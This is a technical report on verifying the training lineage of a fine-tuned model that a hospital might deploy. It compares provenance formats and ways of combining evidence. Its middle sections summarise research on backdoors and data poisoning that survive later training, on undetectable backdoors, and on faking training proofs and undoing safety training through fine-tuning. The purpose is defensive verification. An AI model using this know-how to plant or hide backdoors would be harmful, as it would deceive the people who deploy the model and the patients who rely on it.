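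If the count is present but omits a level, readers must take the number at that level to be zero, so a verifier who forgets to list CLAIMED has asserted that the lineage contains no claimed stage. An empty count means that the file has no dependencies, while an unset count means that the verifier makes no claim about them. For W1 the verifier should leave the count unset, because by giving an empty one the verifier would vouch that W1 has no parent model, and the only evidence for that is developer A's word.

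Under SLSA, producers can add extension fields, but consumers are supposed to ignore any field they don't recognise. If a writer adds an "exclusions" field to a standard summary, some software will probably ignore it and keep the PASSED result. Defining a new predicate type is safer, because programs that don't recognise the type won't use the summary.

C2PA's guidance represents a fine-tuned model as an asset with two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, each with a hash. It recommends that every intermediate checkpoint record the previous checkpoint and the dataset, so the format can express a lineage directly. An optional assertion can hold a hardware attestation. The guidance offers two ways to represent an adapter. One is to treat it as a fine-tuned model, in which case the reader has to know that it cannot work without its base. The other is to treat the base and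 adapter as an ensemble, which would fit W4 better, but detailed guidance for ensembles does not yet exist.

The guidance also accepts a manifest for the final model alone if the developer has no intermediate checkpoints or will not release them. A valid C2PA manifest can therefore omit lineage entirely. The guidance accompanies version 2.2 of the specification, but *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (2026) cites version 2.4, so anyone writing a record should check for newer guidance.

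**CycloneDX** began as an inventory format for software components. Its *Authoritative Guide to Attestations* adds claims with linked evidence, counter-evidence and a written explanation of how the evidence supports the claim. Evidence has an author, a reviewer, a creation date and an optional expiry date, and the entry for an assessor records whether it is a third party. These fields come closest to those in the table above. For the W3 stage, the TEE.fail disclosure would fit as counter-evidence.

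Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard*, which covers version 1.7, also lets a record describe how a model was trained or an audit was carried out, and identify which party supplied a particular field. When two versions of a record have the same serial number, software should use the later one. A hospital that downgrades W3 can therefore publish version 2 without losing version 1.

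CycloneDX's two scores need more caution. The conformance score measures how far a claim meets a requirement, from 0 to 1, and the guide's example is 0.7 when 70 of 100 employees have finished their training. For the requirement "someone other than the developer has backed each stage", W4's lineage would score 0.75 by number of stages and about 0.01 by compute. The schema describes the confidence score, also from 0 to 1, as the confidence that the claim meets the requirement. One assessor could give 0.9 to a claim backed by a zero-knowledge proof and another could give the same score to a claim backed by a trusted colleague's word, so assessors have to describe the backing in the accompanying rationale.

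*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines several of these pieces. The system runs each stage inside trusted hardware, hashes its inputs and outputs, and has the hardware sign a record of the transformation. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its verified inputs, so the signed records form a chain. Atlas stores them as C2PA manifests in a public log that allows additions but not deletions. A verifier checks the signatures and hashes first, then the hardware reports, then the chain. In preliminary tests on two small language models, the system increased training time by less than 8 per cent.

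Atlas joins stages very well as long as every stage is attested, which its design requires. An audited or claimed stage has no hardware-signed record for the next stage to include. The prototype ran into this limit because its BERT case study begins by adapting a pre-trained model, so the original pretraining lies outside the attested chain. Verifiers also trace a lineage only as far back as their policy requires, and a policy that stopped at W3 could pass W4 without reaching the audit or the claim. Spoczynski and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, which leaves the chain exposed to TEE.fail. The software is at an early stage. Lib.rs' *atlas-c2pa-lib* (2025) lists three releases, the last in August 2025.

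| Format | How it joins stages | Where the backing could go | Main weakness for a mixed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto with SCAI | Hash of each file | A new field in a custom predicate | Calls every signed statement an attestation |
| SLSA summary | Matching hashes | Custom level names | The count doesn't show which stage has which backing |
| C2PA | Hashes of ingredients | Attestation assertion, for attested stages | A manifest for the final model alone is valid |
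| CycloneDX | Links between entries | Rationale for the confidence score | The scores have no common scale |
| Atlas | Hash of the previous signed record | Not needed, since every stage is attested | Breaks at the first stage without trusted hardware |

### Whether any format separates the four backings

A short search of standards and preprints in late 2026 found no published format with separate values for proved, attested, audited and claimed stages, though a few come close. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary it survives. They give 0 to an agent's own account, 1 to logs that its provider controls, 2 to records that nobody can alter after committing to them, and 3 to records that nobody could fabricate beforehand. Grade 3 covers both trusted hardware and verifiable inference, so attested and proved evidence would share a grade. The scale doesn't include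 audits because it grades the evidence that an audit uses.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Prasad, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) separates zero-knowledge proofs from hardware attestations, but only for a model's answers, not its training. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, the tool kBs-aibom marks each attribute in an AI inventory as declared, inferred or unresolved. This usefully separates what somebody stated from what the tool worked out, but it doesn't separate proofs from attestations.

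For now, whoever writes the record has to add the backing field. A custom in-toto predicate is probably the best choice, with one statement for each stage, one for each join, and a required backing field that accepts only the four values. An organisation that already uses CycloneDX can record the same information there with little loss.

### A policy that reads the record

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes using each model's record in a promotion gate, a check the model must pass before an organisation trains it further or deploys it. The developer supplies training claims as signed in-toto statements covering the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and run times. Release claims go in a CycloneDX file. Both sets of claims refer to the model by its hash, so nobody can attach them to a different file.

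The gate first checks the file format and refuses formats that can run hidden code when a program opens them. It then verifies any signatures and provenance statements, scans the package for malware and uses findings from the organisation's monitoring tools, if it has them. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the package and gives its reasons in machine-readable form. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signer's identity and is in an unsafe format. The gate quarantines it and lists what the team must supply. If a trial load in an isolated environment then shows suspicious behaviour, such as unexpected network connections, the gate can block the model.

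This is a position paper, and it reports no results. Its design also treats a signed claim as evidence without ranking it against other kinds, so developer A's signed account of pretraining could pass the same test as a proof. A hospital would have to add rules that read the backing and the joins. For W4 they might be:

- Block the model if a proof, quote or signature fails, or if a join has two hashes that conflict and no evidence of a conversion.
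- Quarantine it if a join has no backing, if an entry is past its review date, or if a stage has weaker backing than the intended use requires.
- Otherwise allow it, for that use only.

Under these rules, the first version of the record would go into quarantine because nothing links the auditor's version name to the hash in the quote. The gate's report would list the hash of the audited file as missing. If the auditor then disclosed the February patch in an addendum, the rules would block the model until the developer added the missing stage.

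The last quarantine rule is the hardest to set. The pretraining of nearly every base model is backed only by a claim. A hospital that required an audit of every stage would therefore quarantine almost everything, and its staff would soon approve exceptions by habit. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* describes a plan to measure how often organisations make these exceptions. A workable rule has to require strong evidence only for the stages that matter to the hospital's question.

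## Working out which stages a conclusion depends on

The hospital might ask whether W4 ever learned from patient records, whether its training stayed under a compute limit, or how well it answers medical questions. Each answer depends on different entries in the training record, so the record has no single strength that applies to every question.

A conclusion depends on an entry if the conclusion could be false when that entry is false and all the others are true. Checking each entry this way shows which ones the weakest-link rule has to take into account. The rule ignores the rest, however weak their backing.

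### Six conclusions about W4

The table shows the results of this test on the completed record, with its repaired joins. Here D is the adapter's dataset, and "safety training" means examples in the instruction-tuning data that teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

| Conclusion | Stages and joins needed | Other evidence needed | Resulting backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset X was never used | All four stages and the joins between them | No unrecorded training | Claimed |
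| Total compute is below 10^25 FLOP | All four stages and the joins, but almost entirely the pretraining | No large unrecorded training | Claimed |
| W4 came from W3 by training on D | Adapter stage | None | Proved |
| W4 descends from W1 | Every stage after W1; joins at W1, W2 and W3 | None | Audited |
| Safety training took place and still has effect | Instruction tuning and adapter stage; join at W3 | A check of what the instruction data contains; a test of W4 | Attested for the training run; for the effect, no better than the test |
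| W4 scores s on a test | None | An evaluation bound to the commitment to W4 | That of the evaluation |

All six concern the W4 whose commitment is in the record. A conclusion about the model that hospital staff use also depends on the attested join between that commitment and the server.

### Whether the model ever used a dataset

The conclusion that X was never used depends on every entry in the lineage, because any stage could have used it. Evidence from a single stage is enough to show that the model did learn from X.

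The hospital can't fill the gap by examining weights, even with a full set of checkpoints. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that when a training step used a particular record, a developer may be able to find other data that gives the same update. The checkpoints then fit both a history that includes the record and one that doesn't. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) adds that even a developer who retrains the whole model without the data cannot prove to an outsider that it did so.

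Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, offer a partial remedy. The developer computes the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one record changes the entire order, so a false dataset would no longer match the checkpoints. The developer has to do this before training, so it can't be used for W1. It also doesn't reveal data that the developer leaves out of the declared dataset, because a verifier can't test for records it has never seen. In experiments on a small language model, Choi and colleagues caught undeclared data by repeating the affected part of the run, but they say that an attacker who adds a modest amount of data in a few places would escape detection.

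Training that is missing from the record is even harder to rule out. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips log hashes of the weights they hold at random moments and that inspectors check a random sample of the chips. Smaller runs require more inspections. With the paper's settings (a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end), a company with 1,000 H100s would need about 76 chip inspections a year for a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. For a threshold of 10^22, the size of the medical stage, the same formula gives about 7,600, or more than seven per chip. Training on a few thousand patient records would take far less compute than that, so chip monitoring cannot support a claim that a model was never trained on them.

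### Whether compute is below a limit

The four stages add up to 1.011 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developers had understated all three later stages by a factor of ten, the total would still be only 1.11 × 10^24, so better evidence for those stages would add almost no support to this conclusion.

But with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the conclusion would still be true if developer A had used almost ten times the 10^24 FLOP it reported for pretraining. The hospital needs evidence only that A used less than about 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP. An auditor might establish this from the number of chips A had and how many months it had them, without reading any training logs. If the same check ruled out large unrecorded runs, the conclusion would rise from "claimed" to "audited" while the pretraining entry stayed as it was. With a limit of 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, this method would not work, because an error of 4 per cent in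 A's figure could make the conclusion false.

A minimum is easier to establish than a maximum. The audited medical stage alone supports the statement that W4's lineage used at least 10^22 FLOP.

### Training on D, and descent from W1

"W4 came from W3 by training on D" depends only on the adapter stage, because it would be true whatever W3 was. It is the only conclusion in the table that the proof fully supports. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes its guarantee as covering a path from a public initialisation to the released model. Anyone can examine public starting weights, but W3 is private, so the hospital has only a commitment to it.

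The conclusion that W4 descends from W1 depends on the stages after pretraining and their joins, the weakest of which is audited. It doesn't depend on the pretraining itself, so it would still hold even if Developer A had lied about the compute and the corpus.

There are ways around some of these entries. The weight comparisons described earlier could link W1 to W4 directly. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a zero-knowledge proof that two committed models differ only within a set bound, for example on the overall size of the difference or the number of weights that changed. In symbols, the developer proves that

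W4 − W1 ∈ F,

where F is the set of permitted differences. A proof with a tight enough bound would be strong evidence of shared ancestry. Like the weight comparisons, it would not show which model came first. It would also say nothing about whether W1 itself was sound.

When two routes support the same conclusion, removing either one alone doesn't change the conclusion, so the test above would wrongly suggest that it depends on neither. The hospital should apply the test to each route separately and use the better result.

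### Whether safety training still has effect

The attested quote shows that instruction tuning used a dataset with a particular hash, but someone still has to confirm that the dataset contained safety examples. The conclusion also depends on the adapter stage and the join at W3, because what happened after the training affects whether it still has an effect.

Even perfect evidence for both stages would not settle the second part. The proof shows which data and settings the adapter stage used, but nobody can calculate from these whether the model will still refuse a harmful request, so the hospital has to test W4.

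### What a score depends on

A model's test score can be proved without proving any of its training stages. If the hospital chooses the questions after the developer has committed to W4, and the developer proves the result with a system such as zkLLMPoT, the score is proved even though the pretraining is only claimed. Balan and colleagues note that such proofs could let a regulator confirm a model's performance without seeing its weights.

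If any stage trained on the test questions, W4 may have scored 90 per cent by memorising the answers, without knowing medicine. When the questions have been published, the conclusion "W4 knows medicine" therefore depends on every stage, for the same reason as "X was never used". The hospital can avoid this dependence by writing new questions.

### Why the last proof does not constrain the start

The equation behind the adapter proof, W4 = Train(Π, W3, D, r), can hold for any W3. Anyone who can choose W3 freely can therefore give it an unwanted property, then honestly run and prove the adapter stage from there.

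In the extreme case Choi and colleagues describe, a developer invents a training history by declaring that the initial weights were equal to the final ones. A verifier has nothing to catch, because this history contains no training. A less obvious version starts from weights close to the desired result. For pretraining, the remedy is to derive the initial weights from a seed that the developer cannot choose. This cannot work for the adapter stage because fine-tuning by definition starts from already trained weights, so only the evidence for earlier stages can constrain W3.

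A very small learning rate has nearly the same effect as no training. Because AdamW's steps are about as large as the learning rate, 2,000 steps at a rate of 10^-9 would move an adapter weight by at most about 0.000002. The smallest change in the 14-bit format on the adapter label is about 0.00006, so if the program stored the weights in that format, every update would round to zero. The developer would have a valid proof of 2,000 training steps even though W4 would behave exactly like W3. The learning rate is part of the program Π, so the hospital can look it up if it knows to check.

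In theory, W3 can be built so that even a normal learning rate has no effect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that anyone can rebuild a neural network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but no amount of gradient descent changes its weights, because the gradient is zero for every weight and every loss function. An adapter would not help, since its gradients are calculated from those of the layer it modifies and would also be zero. A loss that never fell would look suspicious, but a malicious supplier could protect only a hidden part of the network and let the rest learn normally.

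Few suppliers would go to this trouble. The more practical question is whether behaviour from early training survives ordinary later training.

### Planted behaviour that survives later training

Much of the evidence on persistence comes from models with backdoors, which behave normally until their input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then do something an attacker chose. Researchers use backdoors because they can measure exactly how often the planted behaviour appears.

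In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and then gave the models clean safety training. The backdoors survived, and were more likely to persist in larger models. The researchers did not plant any backdoors during pretraining, which left open whether pretraining data could have the same effect.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how much data an attacker would need at that stage (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models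 saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

An auditor who works from samples would probably miss the poisoned documents. If 250 were hidden among the roughly 200 million documents in the medical corpus, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of including at least one. The number needed to poison the model might be different for the medical stage, which continues an existing run. But Souly and colleagues got similar results when they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from a half-trained checkpoint. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

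They did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic later training, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which linked a trigger to running an attacker's command on the user's computer. Each model then went through three clean stages: instruction tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one produced the command.

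| Model size (parameters) | Trigger that occurs naturally in the user's request | Rare string inserted into text the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For the largest model and the natural trigger, the rate was 92.0 per cent after instruction tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent at the end. The clean stages had practically no effect on it. The rate had been low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format it would act in. Someone who tested the pretrained checkpoint, as an auditor might test W1, could have missed most of the problem.

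These results are for small models and a fixed command, and counting the best of 32 attempts gives higher rates than a single attempt would. Hu and colleagues also note that many developers now add a phase of high-quality data between pretraining and instruction tuning, and that nobody knows how well planted behaviour survives it. The medical stage resembles such a phase. Even so, the hospital can't assume that three later stages have removed any behaviour planted through the pretraining data.

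Later training sometimes weakens planted behaviour. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that preference training on 10,000 examples reduced a planted behaviour in a 3-billion-parameter model, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. The training also made the model worse at its ordinary work.

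### Safety training that later training undoes

Later training can also remove wanted behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to refuse harmful requests, on data that included compliant answers to harmful requests containing a trigger. The model learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present but otherwise still refused them. Whether it learned this again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

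This experiment is relevant to the hospital because the adapter stage is also a fine-tuning run on a small dataset. The stage's proof would still verify if D contained examples of this kind, and a rule that no example may carry the tag "patient record" would not exclude them.

Developers can also damage safety training by accident, since fine-tuning can unintentionally make a model less safe, according to a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues that Souly and colleagues cite. This doesn't always happen. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the researchers changed what the pretraining data contained about AI, then trained the finished models further on multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rate of misaligned behaviour generally didn't change after the extra training, and the differences due to pretraining persisted.

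The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because some behaviours persist through extensive later training while others are lost after a little. Nobody can yet predict from a list of stages which behaviours will persist. A record of safety training at W3 therefore gives the hospital a reason to expect refusals from W4, but whether W4 refuses still has to be tested.

### Testing the final model instead

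The hospital might ask why it needs the lineage if it has to test W4 anyway. The model's behaviour is what matters to patients, and a bad history that doesn't affect that behaviour does them no harm.

Some conclusions about W4, such as its test score and its error rate on ordinary cases, would hold even if every claim about pretraining were false. If W4 handles 3,000 randomly chosen cases without an error, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on similar cases is below about 0.1 per cent.

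Tests of a model's behaviour give no useful evidence of how much compute its training used, since a large run and a small one could produce the same answers. They can sometimes show that a model was trained on particular data, for example when it repeats a passage from a patient's file, but they can't show that it wasn't. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* summarises research on membership inference, which tries to infer from a model whether a given record was in its training data, and reports that the method can't reliably confirm or refute this for large models.

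Testing can partly support the claim "W4 was trained on D" if someone prepares for the test before training. Balan and colleagues describe vTune, which adds harmless backdoors to the training data so that the customer can later check, without the weights, whether the model responds to them. A response is statistical evidence that fine-tuning took place, but it doesn't reveal which fine-tuning method the developer used. Balan and colleagues also warn that an adversary might defeat vTune.

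Rare and deliberately hidden behaviour is the main difficulty. The bound of 0.1 per cent applies to cases like those in the sample, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned models never produced the command on a standard set of clean prompts, and produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of samples when the researchers removed the trigger from the attack prompts. The poisoned models also kept their ordinary abilities. The largest ones got the first word of a command right 67.2 per cent of the time, against 64.6 per cent for an unpoisoned model. A hospital that ran only such tests would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

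Broad safety tests can miss even problems that have no trigger. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes models that learned false facts from poisoned text during continued pretraining. The false beliefs carried over to new wordings and other languages, yet scores on two alignment benchmarks did not change significantly in six of eight conditions. Testing the specific facts would have found the problem, so for the medical stage, the hospital should test medical facts directly and not rely on a general safety score.

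### What undetectable backdoors rule out

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even better tests would miss some backdoors. Their first backdoor construction can be added to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The attacker adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the component gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, the original classifier answers.

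A tester without the attacker's secret key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, no matter how they choose inputs. This is true even if the tester can read the code, although a careful reader might notice the part that checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoored models that an inspector with the complete weights and training data cannot distinguish from honestly trained ones. They proved this for two simple types of network with one hidden layer, and whether it extends to large language models is an open question. The attacker runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof of training would verify for such a model if the developer chose the seed. The adapter label therefore requires a seed from the hospital.

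*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison the training data is in a much weaker position. If the attacker's labelled examples succeed in teaching a model which inputs count as triggers, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule in the same way. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. Consistent with this, no backdoor in Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to recover.

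The result is reassuring but narrow. The defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which a hospital that doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have. Kaneko's proof covers only reconstructing a trigger rule, which he distinguishes from noticing that a backdoor exists. The proof also doesn't apply if the attacker tampered with the random numbers or wrote directly to the weights.

The lineage helps a tester with that last condition. Given the proof and the hospital's seed, the developer can influence the adapter stage's training only through D, the program Π and the choice of W3. The hospital can read Π and have someone inspect D. For W3 it has the attestation, then the audit, and finally developer A's word. The record doesn't rule out that A edited W1 by hand before signing it, so a hospital worried about deliberate sabotage can't replace the missing evidence with tests.

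If it is worried only about ordinary errors, it will probably learn more from tests on its own cases than from the lineage. Hu and colleagues also suggest checking or restricting what the model can do before its actions take effect, which depends on neither the tests nor the lineage. A W4 that drafts letters for a doctor to read needs much less evidence about its pretraining than one that can change prescriptions.

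## Combining strong and weak evidence along the chain

Once the hospital knows which entries a conclusion depends on, it has to combine their backings. Under the weakest-link rule, the conclusion gets the backing of its worst-supported entry. If the entries are backed by a claim, an audit, a quote and a proof, the hospital treats the conclusion as claimed.

Kenneth Biba worked out an early version of this rule in 1977, for computers that held national security information. He wanted to stop unreliable data from corrupting reliable data, so he gave every program and every file an integrity level. Under his low-water-mark policy, a program that reads a file takes on the file's level if that is lower than its own:

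new level of program = min(level of program, level of file).

From then on, the program can't change any file above its new level. Biba also described an audit version that only tracks levels and blocks nothing. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, reading lowers the program's level in the same way, and a file's level falls to that of any lower-level program that writes to it. A file's level then matches that of the least reliable information that could have affected it.

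The audit version fits training well because a training stage is a program that reads a checkpoint and writes a new one. If W1 is "claimed", the program that reads it drops to "claimed", and so does its output, W2, however carefully the auditor examined the medical stage. W3 and W4 then drop to "claimed" as well.

Biba proved that no sequence of reads and writes can raise a level. He also saw that, because levels only fall, everything may end up at the lowest one. With AI models this would happen almost at once, since the pretraining of nearly every base model is only claimed. But Biba noted that looking more closely at what a program did with its inputs could justify a higher level. Working out which stages a conclusion depends on can also justify one. For example, "W4 came from W3 by training on D" stays proved even though W3 has an ancestor that is only claimed.

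### Merged models and alternative routes

The minimum is right when a conclusion needs every entry. When either of two entries would be enough, the hospital needs another operation. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives the general rule for databases in which every row has a tag, such as a probability or a number of copies. To find the tag for a query's result, multiply the tags of the rows that the query uses together, then add up the products for all the ways of reaching that result.

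"Multiply" and "add" can be any pair of operations that obey the laws of a commutative semiring, which are roughly those of ordinary arithmetic without subtraction. In one of their examples, the fuzzy semiring, multiplying means taking the minimum and adding means taking the maximum. If the order from weakest to strongest is claimed, audited, attested, proved (an assumption that needs questioning later), the rule for a lineage is

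support = maximum over routes of (minimum over the entries on each route).

A merged model shows both operations at work. Suppose the medical company made another model, V, by fine-tuning an adapter directly on W1, and proved that stage. It then averaged the weights of W3 and V on an attested server to get a merged model M. Leaving the joins aside, "M descends from W1" holds if either route does:

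(medical pretraining × instruction tuning × merge) + (V's adapter stage × merge).

The route through W3 is audited because its weakest entry is the medical stage, and the route through V is attested because its weakest entry is the merge. The conclusion gets the better of these two grades, so it is attested.

"No stage behind M used patient records" has no alternative routes. M inherits from both parents, so this conclusion depends on every stage behind either of them and is only as well supported as the weakest one, the claimed pretraining. Taking the maximum would rate the conclusion as proved because of V's proof, which doesn't cover what happened to W2.

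A list of the stages involved is not enough to work out which results an unreliable stage affects. Green and colleagues give an example in which two query results have the same list of contributing rows, r and s, but r alone is enough to derive the first and s alone is enough to derive the second. If s turns out to be unreliable, only the second result is affected. The count of dependencies in an SLSA summary has the same limitation.

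Green and colleagues also prove that one can write the expression with symbols and fill in the tags afterwards, so a record that stores the expression for each conclusion is easy to update. If a newly disclosed hardware flaw reduced the merge's tag to "claimed", "M descends from W1" would fall to "claimed" too, because the merge is on both routes.

### The minimum is only a ceiling

Suppose the hospital gives each stage's statement a probability of being true: 0.70 for the claimed one, 0.90 for the audited one, 0.95 for the attested one and 0.999 for the proved one. These numbers are invented. Nobody appears to have measured how often developers' accounts of pretraining are true, or how often an audited stage later turns out to differ from its description.

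The four statements can't all be true more often than the least likely of them, so the chance that all four hold is at most 0.70. It reaches 0.70 only if the other three never fail unless the claim fails as well. If the statements are independent, the chance is

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.999 = 0.598.

The four statements have failure probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.001, which add up to 0.451. The probability that at least one is false is at most this sum, so the lowest possible probability that all four hold is 0.549, whatever the dependence between them.

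| Change to the record | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.598 | 0.70 |
| Pretraining raised to 0.99 | 0.839 | 0.846 | 0.90 |
| The other three made certain | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only the adapter proof made certain | 0.550 | 0.599 | 0.70 |

Improving the evidence for pretraining alone raises confidence in the lineage more than perfecting the evidence for every other stage. Improving the proof makes almost no difference. This supports using the weakest-link rule to decide which evidence to improve next.

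The rule is less useful for judging how good the whole record is, because its rating doesn't depend on the number of entries. A lineage of ten attested stages, each with a 0.95 chance that its statement is true, would rate as "attested". If the stages were independent, the chance that all ten statements were true would be 0.599, almost the same as the 0.598 for the running example, which rates only as "claimed".

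The joins lower the figure further. If the join at W2 is as reliable as an audit and the join at W3 as reliable as an attestation, the independent result falls from 0.598 to 0.511.

A conclusion can also be more probable than all the statements behind it being true together. For example, total compute can be below 10^25 FLOP even if developer A's exact figure is wrong. The hospital should therefore apply the calculation only to what must be true for the conclusion to hold.

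### Adding evidence for the same stage

Bayes' rule combines different pieces of evidence for the same statement, and the resulting probability can be higher than either piece would support alone. Suppose the hospital assigns a probability of 0.70 to developer A's claim that W1 started from random weights. A laboratory then runs an ancestry test, which compares W1 with known models. In this example, 95 per cent of true claims pass the test and 10 per cent of false ones do.

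Out of 1,000 such claims, 700 would be true, and 665 of those would pass. Of the 300 false claims, 30 would pass. So 665 of the 695 claims that pass would be true, and a pass raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.70 to 0.957. The other 35 true claims and 270 false ones would fail, so a failure would lower the probability to 0.115.

If the other three probabilities stay the same and the statements remain independent, replacing 0.70 with 0.957 raises the chance that all four hold from 0.598 to 0.817. The audited medical stage is then the weakest entry.

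This works only if the 0.70 refers to ancestry alone, but A's signed statement also covers the compute and the corpus. Suppose that, of the 300 false statements, 100 are wrong about ancestry and 200 are wrong only about the corpus or the compute. Those 200 would pass the test at the same rate as true statements, so 190 of them would pass. The 865 passes would then include 665 true statements, these 190, and 10 that are wrong about ancestry, and the probability would rise only to 0.77. A hospital that applied the published error rates to the whole statement would be treating the test as evidence about the corpus, which nobody had examined.

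Passing a second test with the same error rates would raise 0.957 to 0.995 if the two tests' errors were independent. If both tests compare weights in the same way, a developer who shuffles the weights to defeat one will also defeat the other, so the second pass adds little.

### Shared causes

SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* describes the same problem in software. Several parties can check a program by building it from source and comparing the results. If they all use the same flawed build software, one attacker can compromise them all, and their agreement is then no evidence that the program matches its source.

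In the completed record for W4, several entries have something in common:

| Shared cause | Entries that could fail together |
|---|---|
| The medical company supplied the logs, datasets and data tags | The medical stage; what anyone concludes about the instruction data; the rule against tagged examples in the adapter stage |
| One auditor | The medical stage; the joins at W1 and W2 |
| The same chip makers | Instruction tuning; the joins at W3 and at the deployed W4 |
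| One hash function | Every join that relies on comparing hashes |

A shared cause of failure makes a chain more likely to hold but weakens corroboration. Suppose two attested entries are each sound with probability 0.95. When a conclusion needs both, the probability that both are sound is 0.9025 if they fail independently, and 0.95 if a single hardware flaw causes every failure, because they then fail together. When either entry would be enough, the probability that at least one is sound is 0.9975 if they fail independently, but only 0.95 if they share the flaw.

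Assuming independence therefore tends to underestimate how reliable a chain is and overestimate how much corroboration adds. For the four statements behind W4, the low figure of 0.549 would require that no two of them ever fail together, which is hard to imagine when one company ran three of the stages. With the invented inputs, 0.598 to 0.70 is the more plausible range.

Both of the merged model M's routes to W1 pass through the merge, so the routes are not independent. With the same invented probabilities, the route through W3 has a 0.812 chance of holding and the route through V a 0.949 chance. Treating the routes as independent gives a 0.990 chance that at least one holds. If the individual entries are independent, the correct figure is 0.950, because both routes fail if the merge entry is false. Green and colleagues avoid this mistake by tagging each row with an event and calculating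 the probability only at the end.

Shared causes also mean that bad news about one stage can lower the hospital's confidence in another. Suppose the hospital thinks the medical company is honest with probability 0.92. The statement about the medical stage is true with probability 0.97 if the company is honest and 0.10 if it is not. These figures give the 0.90 used above. If the hospital later catches the company lying about the adapter data, the figure for the medical stage should drop from 0.90 to 0.10, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the medical stage itself.

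### Strength and scope

The calculations so far have assumed that the four backings can be ranked by strength. This is roughly true when they all support the same statement. For example, a proof that W3 and D produce W4 is stronger than an attestation quote for the same statement, because a forger would have to break the proof system and not just a chip. But an audit that includes hardware inspections can be stronger than a quote from a server in the developer's own office.

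The ladder can't rank evidence for different statements. On patient records, the adapter proof covers every batch but relies on the tags, while the medical audit checks the text itself but covers only 3,000 documents, so neither is simply better for a hospital worried about patient data.

One piece of evidence definitely outranks another only if its backing is at least as strong and its statement covers everything in the other's. If neither piece meets this test, they can't be ranked, and the label needs to give both strength and scope.

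Biba's levels already had this structure. Each had a class, such as SECRET, and a set of compartments for areas such as logistics or budget control, so two levels could be incomparable. Combining two levels gave the lower class and only the compartments they had in common. Likewise, in a lineage, combining an attested statement about the program and the compute with an audited statement about the compute and the data gives an audited statement about only the compute.

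A simple way to apply this to W4 is to rate each stage separately on each subject:

| Stage | Compute used | Contents of the data | Link from input to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Medical pretraining | Audited | Audited, for a sample | Audited |
| Instruction tuning | Attested, by calculation from the settings | Nothing | Attested |
| Adapter fine-tuning | Proved, by calculation from the settings | Proved for the tags; claimed for their accuracy | Proved |
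| Weakest entry | Claimed | Nothing | Claimed |

The data column has a gap at instruction tuning. The quote for that stage fixes the dataset by its hash but doesn't show what the dataset contains, so this is the weakest entry in the column. A single label per stage would hide the gap, because the stage would be marked "attested", which looks like one of the better entries. The hospital should ask the company for at least a signed statement about the instruction data, which would bring the column up to "claimed".

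### A precedent from digital identity

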